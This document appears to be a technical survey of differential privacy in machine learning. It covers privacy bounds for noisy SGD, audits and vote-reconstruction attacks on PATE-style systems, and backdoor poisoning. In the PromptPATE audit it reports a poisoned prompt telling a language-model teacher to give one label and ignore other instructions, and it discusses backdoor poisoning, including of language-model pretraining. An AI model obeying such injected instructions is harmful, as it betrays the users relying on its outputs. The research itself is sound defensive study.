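Real training makes many passes over the data, so Jane's record keeps coming back. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, showed that the total privacy loss can nevertheless level off. They assumed that every step uses the whole dataset and that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. If that amount is 1, their bound after $T$ steps has the form

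$$A\left(1-e^{-\eta T/2}\right),$$

where $A$ depends on the noise and the number of records but not on $T$. With $\eta=0.01$, the bound reaches 63% of its ceiling after 200 steps and 99% after 1,000. Under composition, it would keep growing in proportion to $T$. Strong convexity produces the ceiling because each step shrinks the differences left by earlier steps, so Jane's old contributions fade while new ones arrive. Chourasia and colleagues also found a loss and a pair of datasets whose leakage matches the bound.

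Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, dropped strong convexity and allowed random batches. They required a convex, smooth loss and confined the parameters to a convex region of diameter $D$, with training moving the model back to the nearest point of the region whenever a step leaves it. With sampling rate $q$, the privacy loss is at most a constant times

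$$\frac{\alpha q^2}{\sigma^2}\,\min\left\{T,\;\frac{Dn}{C\eta}\right\}.$$

The first term comes from ordinary composition. The second is roughly the number of steps it takes for two runs on adjacent datasets to drift to opposite ends of the region, since Jane's record moves the model by about $\eta C/n$ per step on average.

The proof bounds the privacy loss using only the last $\tau$ steps. When those steps begin, the two runs are at most $D$ apart, whatever happened earlier. Composition gives a loss of about $\alpha q^2\tau/\sigma^2$ for what Jane's record contributes during those steps, and amplification by iteration gives a loss proportional to $D^2/\tau$ for the gap that already existed. The two losses are about equal at $\tau=Dn/(C\eta)$, and neither depends on the total number of steps.

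Altschuler and Talwar proved that this bound is the best possible, up to a constant factor, for a wide range of settings. Their lower bound assumes that $D$ is much larger than one gradient step, so the ceiling takes effect only after more than about $n$ steps. A run of 2,500 steps on 50,000 records is much shorter than that, so for the worst convex loss, hiding the intermediate models improves privacy by at most a constant factor. If the loss is strongly convex with minimum curvature $m$, training reaches its ceiling much sooner, after about $1/(\eta m)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

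### What linear losses suggest

That constant factor can still be large in practice. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, proposed to estimate the leakage of a final model by pretending that its loss is linear. The final model then depends only on the sum of all the noisy updates. In the worst case, Jane's gradient has length $C$ and always points the same way, so it shifts the sum by $C$ for every batch that includes her. Measured in units of $C$, a final-model attacker has to distinguish

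$$\mathcal N(0,\,T\sigma^2)\quad\text{from}\quad \mathcal N(K,\,T\sigma^2),\qquad K\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(T,q).$$

The value of read access turns out to depend mostly on $\sigma$. For ten thousand steps with $q=0.01$, the Rényi divergences at order 2 are:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Attacker reads every update | Attacker sees only the final model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.01 |
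| 0.5 | 53 | 4.2 |

At $\sigma=4$, an attacker can't tell from any single step whether Jane was in the batch, so even one who sees every update can do little more than add them up, and the final model already contains that sum. At $\sigma=0.5$, an attacker who sees every update can often identify the steps that used her record, but one who sees only the final model can't, because the sum also includes the noise from all the other steps.

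If every step uses the whole dataset, $K$ is always $T$, so the final model leaks exactly as much as the full sequence of models. A linear loss is convex, so convexity alone does not guarantee any benefit from hiding the intermediate models. A guarantee needs some further condition, such as random batches or a bounded region.

Steinke and colleagues found that their estimate predicts the results of audits on various training procedures, which makes it useful for planning a training run. But it is a heuristic, and they also constructed counterexamples. A trainer who quotes it as a guarantee assumes that the network does not store traces of individual steps.

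### A loss function that remembers every step

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, built a non-convex loss that stores such traces. An attacker who sees all the intermediate models would best guess whether the extra record was used by computing, for each step, the logarithm of how much more likely the noisy result is with the record than without it, and adding up these scores. Annamalai's loss makes training itself compute this sum.

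His model has a single parameter. Its higher digits hold the running total of the scores, and its lower digits hold the latest noisy value. At each step, the gradient separates the two, scores the latest value, adds that score to the total, and cancels the old value to make room for the next. Clipping would normally prevent such large changes, so each change is split across a huge number of records, each contributing a tiny gradient. After training, the attacker reads the total from the final parameter.

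Annamalai tested this on ten billion records of value 0, with or without one extra record of value 1. At proven $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, he averaged five audits of 10,000 training runs each. The measured leakage from the final model matched the proven value every time, both for 100 steps with $q=0.1$ and for 1,024 steps with $q=0.01$. He did not use confidence intervals, so the figures are estimates and not lower limits, but the construction explains the match.

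So no theorem that covers every loss function can guarantee a smaller $\varepsilon$ when the intermediate models are hidden. The clipping, sampling and noise were standard, so someone who can choose only the loss can cancel the benefit of hiding those models, although the composition bound still holds. This loss would not arise by accident, and Annamalai leaves open whether losses used in practice, such as cross-entropy with a standard network, behave the same way.

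### Audits of real networks

Audits with ordinary losses had found much less leakage from final models than the proof allows, but they mostly inserted a mislabelled image and checked the model's loss on it. This attack is weak because the image's gradient may not stay at the clipping length throughout training. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot let the attacker choose the gradients directly. The attacker had to fix the whole sequence of gradients before training began and saw only the final model.

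Their simplest attack picks one parameter at random and inserts a gradient of length $C$ that changes only that parameter. The score is how far the parameter has moved by the end of training. They trained 5,000 models for each experiment. The experiments included two CIFAR-10 networks, with about 62,000 and 11 million parameters. When the attacker inserted the gradient at all 250 steps, the measured leakage matched the composition bound.

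The inserted gradients add up to a shift of $TC$, while the noise grows only to $\sqrt T\,\sigma C$, so the two possible distributions lie $\sqrt T/\sigma$ standard deviations apart. An attacker who saw every update could do no better, because each step carries the same signal and adding the steps together loses no information. Ordinary records barely interfere, since by Cebere and colleagues' rough estimate, the gradients from a batch of 128 contribute only about a hundred-thousandth of $C$ to each parameter in a model with 11 million.

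In a network with only 68 parameters, ordinary gradients did interfere, so the attacker had to simulate training first and choose the parameter that moved least. This brought the audit close to the bound again. The main result also held when the attacker did not know the starting parameters, and when the team fine-tuned only the last layer of a pre-trained network. The team chose its thresholds on the same scores it used for the limits, but those scores were close to Gaussian.

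When the gradient was inserted less often, the measured leakage fell below the composition bound. The team kept 250 insertions but spread them over 1,250 or 6,250 steps, which left the bound unchanged. The gap was larger for the longer run. Noise accumulates in the steps between insertions. If ordinary gradients do not react to the inserted ones, this noise brings the two distributions closer together by a factor of about 2.2 in the shorter run and 5 in the longer one.

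But an early inserted gradient might change the ordinary gradients that follow. It could move the model onto a different slope, where the rest of the data would amplify the difference. Cebere and colleagues simulated the worst case they could devise. They inserted one gradient at the first of 25 steps on a single parameter. At every later step, all gradients in the batch had the largest size that clipping permits, and they pointed one way if the parameter was above a threshold and the other way if it was below. With batches of 16, the leakage after 25 steps matched the composition bound at every noise level from $\sigma=1$ to $\sigma=8$. With smaller batches and enough noise, the leakage settled at a lower level but did not fall to zero, whereas for convex losses it would keep falling during training.

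Cebere and colleagues note that Annamalai's construction also relies on large batches, and they consider small batches important in practice. But private training often uses very large batches. The CIFAR-10 run that Agrawal and colleagues audited had an expected batch of about 4,100 records and $\sigma\approx2.6$, well inside the range where hiding the intermediate models doesn't help if the loss is worst-case. The more relevant doubt is whether a real network has such a loss. Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that one record could influence the other records' gradients so effectively.

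### Bounds without convexity

Some theorems cover non-convex losses but need other assumptions. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) proves that the privacy loss levels off exponentially fast if training keeps the parameters within a bounded region, without assuming convexity or smoothness. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) also assumes a bounded region, and requires the gradient to change in a controlled way as the parameters move. Smoothness is one way to meet this condition.

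In a bounded region, two runs can never be more than $D$ apart, so the noise in the final step alone guarantees some finite privacy bound. The bound is useful only if it is low. In Chien and Li's bound for smooth losses, each later step can widen an existing gap by a factor of up to $c=1+\eta\beta$, so its noise does less to hide the original difference. Over an endless run, the useful noise adds up to at most $1/(c^2-1)$ steps' worth, which is fewer than five steps when $\eta\beta=0.1$. For convex losses, $c=1$ and there is no such limit.

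Chien and Li accordingly find that non-convex training has a higher ceiling and takes longer to reach it. They estimated the required constants for a small two-layer network, but do not claim that neural networks satisfy their condition in general. Cebere and colleagues consider the bounded region in Asoodeh and Diaz's theorem unrealistic for large networks. These results are consistent with the counterexamples, which show only that a bound is impossible without extra assumptions.

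Three papers from 2025 extend the hidden-state approach to other settings. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* gives bounds for releasing the final model, the average of all the models, or any chosen set of intermediate models. The last case covers an intruder who steals a few saved checkpoints, which is more likely than one who watches every step, but the analysis applies only to least-squares regression, which is convex. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* applies amplification by iteration to networks of devices that train without a central server, and again needs contractive updates. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* studies training that estimates gradients from loss values.

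A trainer who keeps a neural network's intermediate models secret therefore has no sound basis for quoting a smaller $\varepsilon$ than the composition bound gives. The bound also limits what an intruder can gain by reading those models, but nobody knows how large the gain is for ordinary records.

| Training | What hiding the intermediate models gains | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convex and smooth, one pass in a known order | The bound for the first of $n$ records is $n$ times smaller; the last gains nothing | Proved |
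| Strongly convex and smooth | The privacy loss stops growing after about $1/(\eta m)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors | Proved |
| Convex and smooth, bounded region | The privacy loss stops growing after about $Dn/(C\eta)$ steps | Proved, and optimal up to a constant factor |
| Linear, whole dataset at every step | Nothing | Proved |
| Non-convex, any loss permitted | Nothing in the worst case | Shown by a counterexample and confirmed by audit |
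| Non-convex, bounded region and controlled gradients | The privacy loss stops growing, but later and at a higher level than for convex losses | Proved; doubtful for large networks |
| Neural network, crafted gradient at every step | Nothing | Measured |
| Neural network, crafted gradient at every 5th or 25th step | Less measured leakage | Measured; a stronger attack might close the gap |
| Neural network, ordinary records and a standard loss | Perhaps a good deal when $\sigma$ is small, if the linear heuristic is right | Unknown |

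## PATE against a poisoned record and repeated queries

Unlike noisy SGD, PATE depends on keeping its teachers and their raw votes secret. Its whole guarantee comes from the noise added to the votes, as *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (2020) notes, so it covers only the released labels and the student. PATE lacks pan-privacy, which Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, describe as a stronger property that requires an algorithm to stay private even if an adversary sees its internal state. Abadi and colleagues noted in 2017 that the owner can discard the teachers, "and any secrets they keep", once the student is trained. This protects against an intruder who arrives later, but not against one who has already copied the teachers.

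An attacker who sees only the released labels has a harder task. They might insert a record into the private data or choose which examples the teachers label, for instance by adding examples to the public pool.

### The cost of a query

A poisoned record goes to one teacher, and at worst it changes that teacher's vote on every query. Each changed vote costs at most $\alpha/\sigma^2$ at Rényi order $\alpha$, so $k$ queries together give

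$$\varepsilon=\frac{k\alpha}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}.$$

For 1,000 queries with $\sigma=40$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the first term is $0.625\,\alpha$. The sum is smallest near $\alpha=5.3$, where $\varepsilon\approx3.3+2.7=6.0$. With the same $\sigma$ and $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ would be about 1.8 for 100 queries and about 23 for 10,000.

This bound holds however the other teachers vote, even if the attacker wrote all their training data and chooses each query after seeing the previous labels. The bound is the same whether the attacker poisons one of a teacher's records or all of them, because the teacher still has only one vote.

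Privacy loss is greatest in a near-tie, where a single vote has the most influence, and much lower when the teachers agree. Let $q$ be the probability that noise makes some label other than the leading one win. The difference between two noisy counts has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so Papernot and colleagues (2018) could bound $q$ by adding the probabilities that each rival overtakes the leader. They then used the worst-case guarantee to show that if $q$ is tiny on one dataset, it is also tiny on every adjacent one. An observer almost always sees the same leading label with either dataset and learns almost nothing, so the privacy loss tends to zero as $q$ does.

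Papernot and colleagues released 3,098 labels to train their student on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, at $\varepsilon=4.96$ with $\delta=10^{-6}$. The worst-case formula gives $\varepsilon$ above 12, even without the small additional privacy loss from checking whether the teachers agree strongly enough to release a label.

Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, calculated the cost exactly for given votes. Label $c$ wins if its noisy count takes some value $x$ and all the other noisy counts are lower, so

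$$\Pr[c\text{ wins}]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac1\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{x-n_c}{\sigma}\right)\prod_{i\ne c}\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-n_i}{\sigma}\right)dx ,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. Computing these probabilities before and after one teacher changes its vote gives the exact Rényi divergence. For 250 teachers, two labels, $\sigma=40$ and order 2, the three methods compare as follows:

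| Cost of one query | Votes split 210–40 | Votes split 125–125 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case formula | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| Data-dependent bound of 2018 | 0.00036 | 0.00125 |
| Exact calculation | 0.00002 | 0.0008 |

The exact figures show how much room the 2018 analysis leaves for improvement, but they are not guarantees, because each describes only one change of votes. A guarantee for every dataset would require the largest value over all pairs of neighbouring histograms, and there are too many pairs to check one by one.

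A data-dependent $\varepsilon$ reveals something about the private records, so it needs its own noise. That noise must be fairly large, because one record can change a teacher's vote on every query and so shift the total $\varepsilon$. Papernot and colleagues therefore scaled the noise to the total's smooth sensitivity, which measures how much the total could change on datasets close to the actual one and gives less weight to datasets further away. Publishing $\varepsilon$ this way raised it from about 2.00 to 2.52 for MNIST and from 4.96 to 5.45 for SVHN, plus noise with standard deviations of 0.385 and 0.350 respectively. They chose some of the settings with full access to the data, so a real deployment would probably do somewhat worse.

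A server that stops answering when its data-dependent total reaches a budget has a similar problem, because its stopping point depends on the votes.

### An audit with one extra record

Chadha and colleagues also measured how much an attacker can learn in practice. They compared the labels that a system releases with and without one chosen record in its training data, and tried three attackers:

- The natural-record attacker adds a correctly labelled copy of a test example, then asks the system to label that example again and again.
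- The poisoned-record attacker does the same with a wrongly labelled copy.
- The ordinary-query attacker adds a poisoned record but cannot choose the queries, which are ordinary test examples.

The ordinary-query attacker best indicates what a released student leaks, because the student trains on labels for ordinary public examples. Repeated queries are a threat when clients can query the teachers directly, or when someone can fill the public pool with duplicates and see the returned labels.

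Besides PATE, they audited three related systems. CaPC (Confidential and Private Collaboration) extends PATE to separate organisations that each keep their own data and train their own teacher. One organisation sends an encrypted example to the others, their models vote on its label, and the sender learns only the noisy winner. In PromptPATE, each teacher is a language model with a private example in its prompt. Private-kNN has no trained teachers. For each query, it draws a random fifth of the records, finds the 200 most similar to the query, and counts their labels as votes.

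A single noisy label reveals so little that the audit needed about 100 million trials per query. Retraining hundreds of teachers that many times is infeasible, so Chadha and colleagues trained a limited number of real ensembles, estimated how often a teacher picks each label with and without the extra record, and simulated votes from those frequencies. For each query, they sorted the possible labels into two groups and used the frequency of each group to calculate a lower bound on the Rényi divergence. They then added up the bounds over 1,000 queries, or 200 for PromptPATE. They used Rényi divergences because lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ do not add up in this way.

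The sum is sound for PromptPATE, where the votes are fixed and only the noise varies. It is less secure for PATE and CaPC. There, the accidents of one training run affect all of an ensemble's answers at once, so the answers are not independent and the sum may overstate what the whole sequence reveals. Chadha and colleagues also converted their results to $\varepsilon$ at $\delta=10^{-6}$ with a formula that, as they acknowledge, is valid only for upper bounds. The ranking of attackers and systems is therefore more reliable than any single value:

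| System | Repeated query | Ordinary queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PATE | Least leakage relative to the exact calculation; a poisoned record leaks more than a natural one | Negligible |
| CaPC | More than PATE; both kinds of record leak about equally | More than PATE |
| PromptPATE | Close to the maximum; both kinds of record leak about equally | Substantial |
| Private-kNN | Far below the worst-case bound; both kinds of record leak about equally | Less than with a repeated query |

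Every system leaked much more when the attacker controlled the queries. Ordinary queries leak less partly because the teachers agree on most of them, so no single vote has much influence. Also, a record that changes a teacher's answer to one example usually doesn't change its other answers.

The differences between PATE, CaPC and PromptPATE come from how reliably one record can change a vote. PATE shuffles the records before dividing them among the teachers, so the extra record is grouped with different records in each run and may or may not change its teacher's answer, though a wrong label makes a change more likely. In CaPC each party's dataset is fixed, so an attacker can find a record that flips the same party's vote nearly every time.

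A PromptPATE teacher has only one private example, so an attacker who replaces it controls the teacher. Chadha and colleagues tried four poisoned prompts and reported the most damaging one for each dataset. One contained an instruction to give every text the same label and ignore any other instruction. A record like this can change the teacher's vote on all 200 queries, which a mislabelled photograph cannot do.

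In Private-kNN, a poisoned record can vote only if it is among the 200 sampled records closest to the query. Attackers who had to use a real text could influence relatively few queries. When Chadha and colleagues let the attacker write the record's feature vector directly, leakage on the text datasets doubled. The best vectors were so close to nearly every query that their records voted whenever they were sampled.

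PATE leaked a negligible amount under ordinary queries, but a better attack might increase the leakage. Chadha and colleagues tried to design records that would change a teacher's answers to many queries at once, but these did no better than simple mislabelled ones. They suggest poisoning several of one teacher's records together, but did not test this. PATE's random shuffling seems to help in practice, although the privacy proof does not account for it.

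### Recovering the votes from repeated queries

Repeated queries can reveal more than the effect of one record. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* showed that a client can reconstruct the vote histogram, which PATE never publishes, by repeating queries.

Their attacker sends the same example many times and records how often each label wins. An integral gives each label's probability of winning for a given vote histogram, so the attacker uses gradient descent to find a histogram that would produce the observed frequencies. Those frequencies depend only on the differences between the counts, so the attacker then shifts every count by the same amount until the total equals the number of teachers.

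The researchers tested this on votes that Papernot and colleagues had published for ensembles of 250 teachers. They drew 15 histograms from MNIST and 15 from SVHN, with strong, medium and weak agreement among the teachers. They set $\sigma=40$ and let the attacker use the same privacy budget that Papernot and colleagues had used to train their students, an $\varepsilon$ of 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN. On average, the reconstructed histograms put 11% of the votes under the wrong label for MNIST and 5% for SVHN.

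These errors are less impressive than they look, because many of the histograms are lopsided. Assigning all 250 votes to the leading label would misplace about 28% of the votes in the MNIST sample and 11% in the SVHN sample. The attack still cuts that error by more than half.

More noise made the attack more accurate. Without noise, the leading label always wins and the attacker learns nothing about the rest. Noise lets other labels win occasionally, and how often they win reveals how many votes they have. In one MNIST histogram, 214 of 250 teachers chose the same label. The nine other labels together win only about 9 times in 10,000 queries at $\sigma=40$, which is too few to tell them apart, but about 3,000 times at $\sigma=100$.

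The researchers ran 10,000 queries per histogram at noise levels from 40 to 100. In many cases, extra noise reduced both the attacker's error and the privacy loss from the queries. But at $\sigma=400$ the error was rising again, and with unlimited noise every label would win equally often, regardless of the votes.

This result is consistent with the differential privacy guarantee, which limits how much one training record can change the released labels. One record can change only one of the 250 votes. The reconstructed MNIST histograms misplaced about 28 votes on average, so they cannot show whether Jane's record was in the data. They show how the ensemble responds to the queried example, which differential privacy is not designed to hide.

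Any harm therefore falls mainly on the person the query describes, who need not be in the training data. To show this, the researchers trained 250 teachers to predict from census data whether someone earns more than \$50,000, with the education columns removed. Teachers tend to disagree about members of small groups, because each has seen only a few and has learned different chance patterns from its own data. The attacker guessed that a person had a PhD whenever fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed.

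On a test set with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, 75% of the people the attacker picked out had one. But only about 1% of the people in the dataset have a PhD, and at that rate only about 3% of the people picked out would have one. The attack therefore gives a statistical hint, which might still be enough to discriminate against a group, but it doesn't reliably expose individuals. The results were similar when the attacker first had to recover the histograms through queries, though this was tested on only 20 people.

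One defence is to store each answer and return it whenever the same query comes back. Chadha and colleagues recommend this too, since it would also stop their repeat-query attackers. An attacker could try to get around it by changing the example very slightly each time. In CaPC, the parties cannot recognise a repeat because the queries are encrypted. A cap on the number of queries could hinder honest clients, who may need thousands of labels to train a student.

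### Teachers who collude

In CaPC, some of the teachers may belong to the attacker. The parties could be rival hospitals, and each knows how its own model voted. If several of them pool their votes and one also reconstructs the histogram, they can subtract their own votes and see how the remaining parties voted. CaPC's cryptography hides the query from the parties that answer it but doesn't prevent this attack, so the protection of their training data still depends on the noise.

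In the abstract of a 2024 master's thesis, also titled *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, Jiaqi Wang writes that attacks become "drastically more potent" as the attacker controls more participants. Wang reports no experiment with corrupted teachers to support this, but a simple calculation shows what collusion could achieve.

Suppose 249 of 250 teachers collude to find out how the last one votes on an example with only two plausible labels. They split their own votes 125 to 124, so the last vote makes the count either 126–124 or 125–125. At $\sigma=40$, the first label wins 51.4% of the time with a 126–124 count and 50% with a 125–125 count, so a single answer reveals almost nothing about the last vote. If the colluders repeat the query 1,000 times, they can guess that vote with 67% accuracy, and with 10,000 repeats their accuracy rises to 92%.

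The attacker would learn far less if the teachers were honest. With the 210–40 split, one changed vote alters the minority label's expected number of wins by only about 0.2 in 1,000 queries, too little to detect. Collusion lets the attacker turn a query that would reveal almost nothing into one of the most revealing kind.

The worst-case bound assumes nothing about the other teachers' votes, so 1,000 queries still give $\varepsilon\approx6.0$ for the honest teacher's data, however many of the others collude. The data-dependent analysis also remains valid, but it is no longer much tighter, because near-ties incur the full worst-case privacy loss. Colluding teachers could create near-ties to use up the privacy budget before the student has enough labels.

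Withholding labels when agreement among teachers is weak only slows attackers down. In their MNIST experiment, Papernot and colleagues required the leading label's vote count to reach 200 after adding noise with a standard deviation of 150. A 125–125 tie passes that check 31% of the time.

The bound holds only if the colluders do not know the noise. If one of them generates it, or can read the noisy counts together with the noise, the group can recover the last teacher's vote from a single query.

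## Backdoors planted in the training data of noisy SGD and PATE

An attacker who can insert training records may be more interested in planting a backdoor in the model than in learning about other people's data. Differential privacy limits how much one poisoned record can help the attacker, but attackers can usually insert several, and the limit weakens exponentially with the number of records.

### Group privacy

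Suppose an attacker inserts $k$ records one at a time. Let $p_0$ be the probability that training on the clean data produces the outcome the attacker wants, and $p_i$ the probability after $i$ insertions. Each dataset in this chain differs from the one before by a single record, so $p_i\le e^{\varepsilon}p_{i-1}+\delta$. Applying this $k$ times gives

$$p_k\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}p_0+\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)\;=\;e^{k\varepsilon}p_0+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

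This is group privacy. Altering a record counts as two changes here, because it removes one record and inserts another. *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) states the same formula but counts an alteration as one change, so the meaning of $k$ depends on how a paper defines adjacent datasets.

If $\varepsilon=1$ and an outcome has a 1% chance without poisoning, then, ignoring $\delta$, one poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, three to at most 20%, and four to at most 55%. For five records the formula gives 148%, so it no longer limits the chance. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit stays below 100% for up to 46 records.

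With $\delta=10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the $\delta$ term adds only 0.03 percentage points to the bound at four records. But it grows at the same exponential rate and passes 100% at thirteen records, where the bound no longer limits the probability of any outcome, even one that never happens on clean data.

The formula depends on the number of poisoned records, not on their share of the dataset. At the same $\varepsilon$, it gives the same result for five poisoned records in a million as for five in a thousand, although a larger dataset makes a small $\varepsilon$ easier to reach. The success of real attacks may also depend on the number. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that a nearly constant number of poisoned samples is enough to attack pretraining across language models of different sizes.

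For noisy SGD, the formula is more pessimistic than it needs to be, because it uses only $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and ignores the shape of the noise. If the trainer clips every gradient, $k$ poisoned records can shift the noisy sum at most $k$ times as far as one record can. Suppose that one record shifts the result of the whole training run by at most $\mu$ standard deviations of Gaussian noise. Then $k$ records can raise the probability of an outcome from $p_0$ to at most

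$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0)+k\mu\right).$$

This holds exactly when every step uses the whole dataset, and it is usually a fair approximation for many steps with random batches. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, $\mu$ is about 0.27, which gives these limits for the same 1% outcome:

| Poisoned records | Limit from $\varepsilon$ alone | Limit from Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
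| 3 | 20% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 10% |
| 5 | None | 16% |
| 10 | None | 64% |
| 20 | None | 99.9% |

The Gaussian calculation extends the protection from four records to perhaps ten. Unlike the guarantee for Jane's privacy, it holds only if the trainer clips the attacker's gradients too.

### A limit on the attacker's gain

Attackers often want something that comes in degrees, such as a high error rate on certain inputs. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derived a bound for such goals. Let $c(\theta)\ge 0$ measure how far a trained model falls short of what the attacker wants, and let $J(D)$ be the average of this cost over the randomness of training on $D$. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the integral, over all $a\ge0$, of the probability that the quantity exceeds $a$. With $\delta=0$, one record can change each of those probabilities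 by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so it can change their integral by no more than that. If the attacker changes $k$ records to turn $D$ into $\tilde D$,

$$J(\tilde D)\;\ge\; e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D).$$

For $\delta>0$ the argument needs a maximum possible cost $B$, and the bound becomes

$$J(\tilde D)\;\ge\; e^{-k\varepsilon}\left(J(D)+\frac{B\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)-\frac{B\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

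The attacker can never bring the cost to zero when $\delta = 0$, but a positive $\delta$ lets the right-hand side reach zero after finitely many poisoned records, at which point there is no guarantee.

Under the simpler bound, an attacker must change at least $\frac1\varepsilon\log\tau$ records to cut the cost by a factor of $\tau$. A tenfold cut therefore takes at least 24 records at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and at least three at $\varepsilon=1$.

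For a backdoor, the cost can be 1 if the backdoor fails and 0 if it works. In the earlier example, $J(D)$ is then 0.99, and with five poisoned records at $\varepsilon=1$ the failure rate must be at least 0.67%. The bound therefore still limits the attacker's success rate, but only to 99.3%. Ma and colleagues also proved a version for negative costs, which reduces to group privacy when a working backdoor is scored as $-1$.

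They then built attacks to see how much of this room an attacker can use. The attacker knows the whole dataset and the training algorithm but not the noise, and picks $k$ records and adjusts them by gradient descent, as if they were the parameters of a model, to lower the average cost. They attacked linear and logistic regression with noise added either to the loss function before training or to the parameters afterwards, so the results do not directly concern noisy SGD or PATE.

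On a synthetic dataset of 317 points at $\varepsilon=0.1$, changing ten records achieved little. When the goal was to push the model towards chosen parameters, the attacker's cost was 3.43 after ten changes, compared with 1.20 when the attacker could change every record. On a real dataset of 1,598 red wines at $\varepsilon=1$, changing 100 records, about 6%, substantially raised the predicted quality of a bad wine. With that many changes, the theorem allows the cost to fall by a factor of $e^{100}$, so it offers no practical protection.

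The attacks never reached the theoretical bound. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attacks may be too weak, or that the bound may be loose because the only property of the training algorithm it uses is privacy. Both explanations are plausible, and the neural network experiments below support the second for the usual kind of attack.

### Noisy SGD and PATE against the same backdoor

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, compared several private methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They chose two classes at random, put a 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of half the training images from one class, and relabelled those images as the other class. The attack succeeds if adding the patch to a test image from the first class makes the model assign that image to the second. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time on CIFAR-10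 and 100% on MNIST, while accuracy on clean images was 91.2% and 98.9% respectively.

Half of one class is about 5% of all the training images, or 2,500 in CIFAR-10. Razmi and colleagues also tested smaller attacks. They give poison rates as shares of one class, so a 10% rate in CIFAR-10 means about 500 images, or 1% of the data.

Besides noisy SGD and PATE, the experiments also included two methods with label differential privacy, which hides each record's label but not its other contents. LP-2ST replaces some labels at random and trains in two stages. ALIBI adds noise to the labels and then uses Bayesian inference to recover some of the lost information during training. Because their $\varepsilon$ covers only the labels, it is not comparable with the $\varepsilon$ of noisy SGD or PATE.

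At $\varepsilon=1$ and poison rates up to 10% of the class, noisy SGD and both label-private methods stopped the attack almost completely, at a cost of about 10% in accuracy. The attack became more successful as the rate rose. Razmi and colleagues then looked for the weakest privacy setting that still held the attack to 1% success when a tenth of the class was poisoned. On CIFAR-10 they found:

| Method | Largest $\varepsilon$ that stops the attack | Accuracy |
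| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy SGD | 2 | 88.7% |
| PATE | No noise, so no privacy guarantee | 85.0% |
| ALIBI (labels only) | 2 | 89.5% |
| LP-2ST (labels only) | 0.9 | 79.9% |

This is a good result for noisy SGD, because accuracy falls by less than three percentage points. Group privacy cannot explain it, because for 500 records at $\varepsilon=2$ the formula allows an increase by a factor of $e^{1000}$. The CIFAR-10 model started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and private training adjusted only its final layers. Training a whole network privately would probably reduce accuracy more.

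The outcome depended heavily on settings that have no simple relation to $\varepsilon$. More noise lowered both attack success and accuracy, by proportions that varied with the optimiser. With heavy noise and a low learning rate, the backdoor succeeded more often at a very small clipping length than at some larger ones. Razmi and colleagues speculate that a model trained this way can hardly learn what ordinary images look like but still learns the patch, which is striking and always the same.

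PATE was the most successful method in their tests, mainly for reasons other than its noise. They kept a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images as the public set, divided the rest among 200 teachers, and asked for labels on all 10,000 public images. Using more teachers left each with less data, which weakened the backdoor but also lowered the teachers' accuracy. The most effective setting was the vote threshold below which PATE withholds a label. Raising it removed many triggered images from the student's training data, because teachers disagreed more about them than about clean images, and it barely reduced accuracy on clean images. For MNIST, the preferred threshold was 150 votes out of 200.

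Noise on the votes also reduced the attack's success, but accuracy fell steeply. Even with noise nearly as large as the entire vote (a noise level of 175), PATE had an $\varepsilon$ of about 4 for 10,000 labels. The version of PATE that resisted the backdoor best used a threshold without noise, so it was not differentially private. Its protection came from splitting the data and requiring agreement. Such voting schemes can also give proofs for individual predictions, which the privacy guarantee does not.

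### Clipping or noise?

Clipping may explain noisy SGD's resistance if group privacy can't. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) proposed it as the main candidate in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They observed that poisoned records tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones, because a wrong label contradicts what the model has learned elsewhere. Clipping removes much of the extra influence this gives poisoned records. They varied the clipping length and the noise separately to see what each contributed.

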